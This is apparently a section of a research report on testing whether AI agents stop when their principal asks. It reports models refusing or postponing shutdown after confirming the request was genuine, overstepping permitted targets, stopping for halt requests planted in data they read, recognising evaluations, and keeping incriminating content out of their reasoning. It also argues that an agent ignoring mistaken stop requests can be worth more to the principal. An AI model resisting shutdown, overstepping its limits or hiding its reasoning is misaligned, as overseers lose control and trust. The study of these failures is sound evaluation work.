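Some responses are consistent with an agent pursuing the task as written. In one, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the request, so doubt about who sent it can't explain them.

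Other cases look like misreadings. Kimi took a budget warning that told it to stop as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-chat, Qwen did worst when given the plain order to stop, failing to comply 18% of the time. But in nearly half of the non-compliant responses to that order, almost all of which were Qwen's, the model agreed to stop and then used the command for postponing. Counting these responses as resistance roughly doubles Qwen's rate.

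When models couldn't check signatures, the wording of the request greatly affected whether they stopped. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 failed to stop after 70% of the budget warnings but only 4% of the overseer's emergency halts. Biyani and colleagues also gave 19 models just the plain order, once on each of 50 SWE-bench tasks. Seven models, including Fable 5, stopped every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 failed to stop 44% of the time and the small Qwen 3.5 9B failed 78% of the time. Testing Fable 5 with only that order on those tasks would have missed the failures found on Terminal-Bench.

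Stopping too readily is also a fault, because a shutdownable agent stops for its principal, not for anyone who can write in a file. In another test without signatures, the team planted the overseer's halt request in data that the models read during their tasks. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 planted requests, Grok for 15, GPT-5.6 Sol for 12, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. Three of the models that best obeyed genuine requests were thus the easiest for an outsider to stop.

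Models may behave differently if they recognise a test. Two other AI models estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. For SWE-chat, their average estimate rose from 0.43 before the shutdown request to 0.79 after it, close to the 0.81 they gave transcripts of real use. They gave the two benchmarks about 0.95 and 0.98. The SWE-chat tests are therefore harder to spot, but these estimates don't show what the tested models themselves recognised.

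### Models from autumn 2026

ShutdownMod does not cover GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for a related test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-6 Astra never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards.

OpenAI's test can't stand in for a shutdown test, because a model that often oversteps its limits can still stop when asked. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the best models in ShutdownMod at stopping on request, but it overstepped its limits almost half the time in OpenAI's test.

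OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda relied partly on Gemini's reasoning to explain its behaviour, and that method will be weaker with models like GPT-6 Astra.

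### A protocol for testing an agent

Testing whether a stop makes an agent more useful to its principal requires four sets of measurements, all taken on the kind of work the agent will do.

1. **Task performance.** Run the agent without interruption and score its results against the task as written. Repeat some runs after telling the agent that someone may stop it, in case this changes how it works.
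2. **Compliance.** Send requests at different points in the work. Include clear orders, vague remarks such as "I think that's enough for today", and forged requests. For a vague remark, pausing to ask what the principal meant should count as a good response. Record refusals, delays, silent continuation and garbled responses separately, and check that the program running the agent has really stopped.
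3. **Influence over requests.** Give the agent opportunities to make a request more or less likely, for example through what it reports to its principal, and compare its behaviour with runs in which nobody can stop it.
4. **Value to the principal.** Let the principal, or someone with the same information, decide when to stop the agent. Save the state at each request, then run one copy in which the agent stops and another in which it continues, and score both results by the principal's interests.

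When an agent fails to stop, the tester can give another copy of the model the same transcript and ask what the principal wants. If the copy answers correctly, it is less likely that the agent misread the request. The tester can then repeat the test with the same wording but a more important task, to see whether the agent weighs the request against the work.

The fourth measurement can change how we judge an agent. Suppose a tester gives agents 100 folders to delete. As in the earlier file example, 80 of the deletions are worth 10 each, the other 20 are worth −20 each, and stopping is worth 0. The principal asks each agent to stop on 15 of the bad deletions and, by mistake, on 4 of the good ones.

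| Agent | Deletions completed | Requests obeyed | Average value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't be stopped | 100 | 0 of 19 | 4.0 |
| Obeys every request | 81 | 19 of 19 | 6.6 |
| Ignores two correct requests | 83 | 17 of 19 | 6.2 |
| Ignores two mistaken requests | 83 | 17 of 19 | 6.8 |

The last two agents perform equally well on the task and comply equally often, but one is worth less to the principal than the fully obedient agent and the other is worth more. With only two ignored requests, the tester couldn't tell whether the more valuable agent had good judgement or was lucky. A few more ignored requests of each kind would make it easier to tell.

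The existing tests omit most of this. The maths experiment examined whether models interfere with a shutdown, but continuing did no significant harm, so the experiment can't show how valuable stopping was. ShutdownMod measures compliance across a range of requests, but Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would pass if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown. ShutdownMod also blocks the commands that models issue after a request, so we don't see what the models would have done next. Because its requests come at random, it can't show what a principal gains from a well-judged stop.

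The number of tests needed depends on the failure rate the principal can accept. An agent that stops every time in 50 independent tests could still fail about 6% of the time, and it takes about 300 tests without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. Ten requests to stop in the same task aren't ten independent tests, because a model tends to respond to them similarly.
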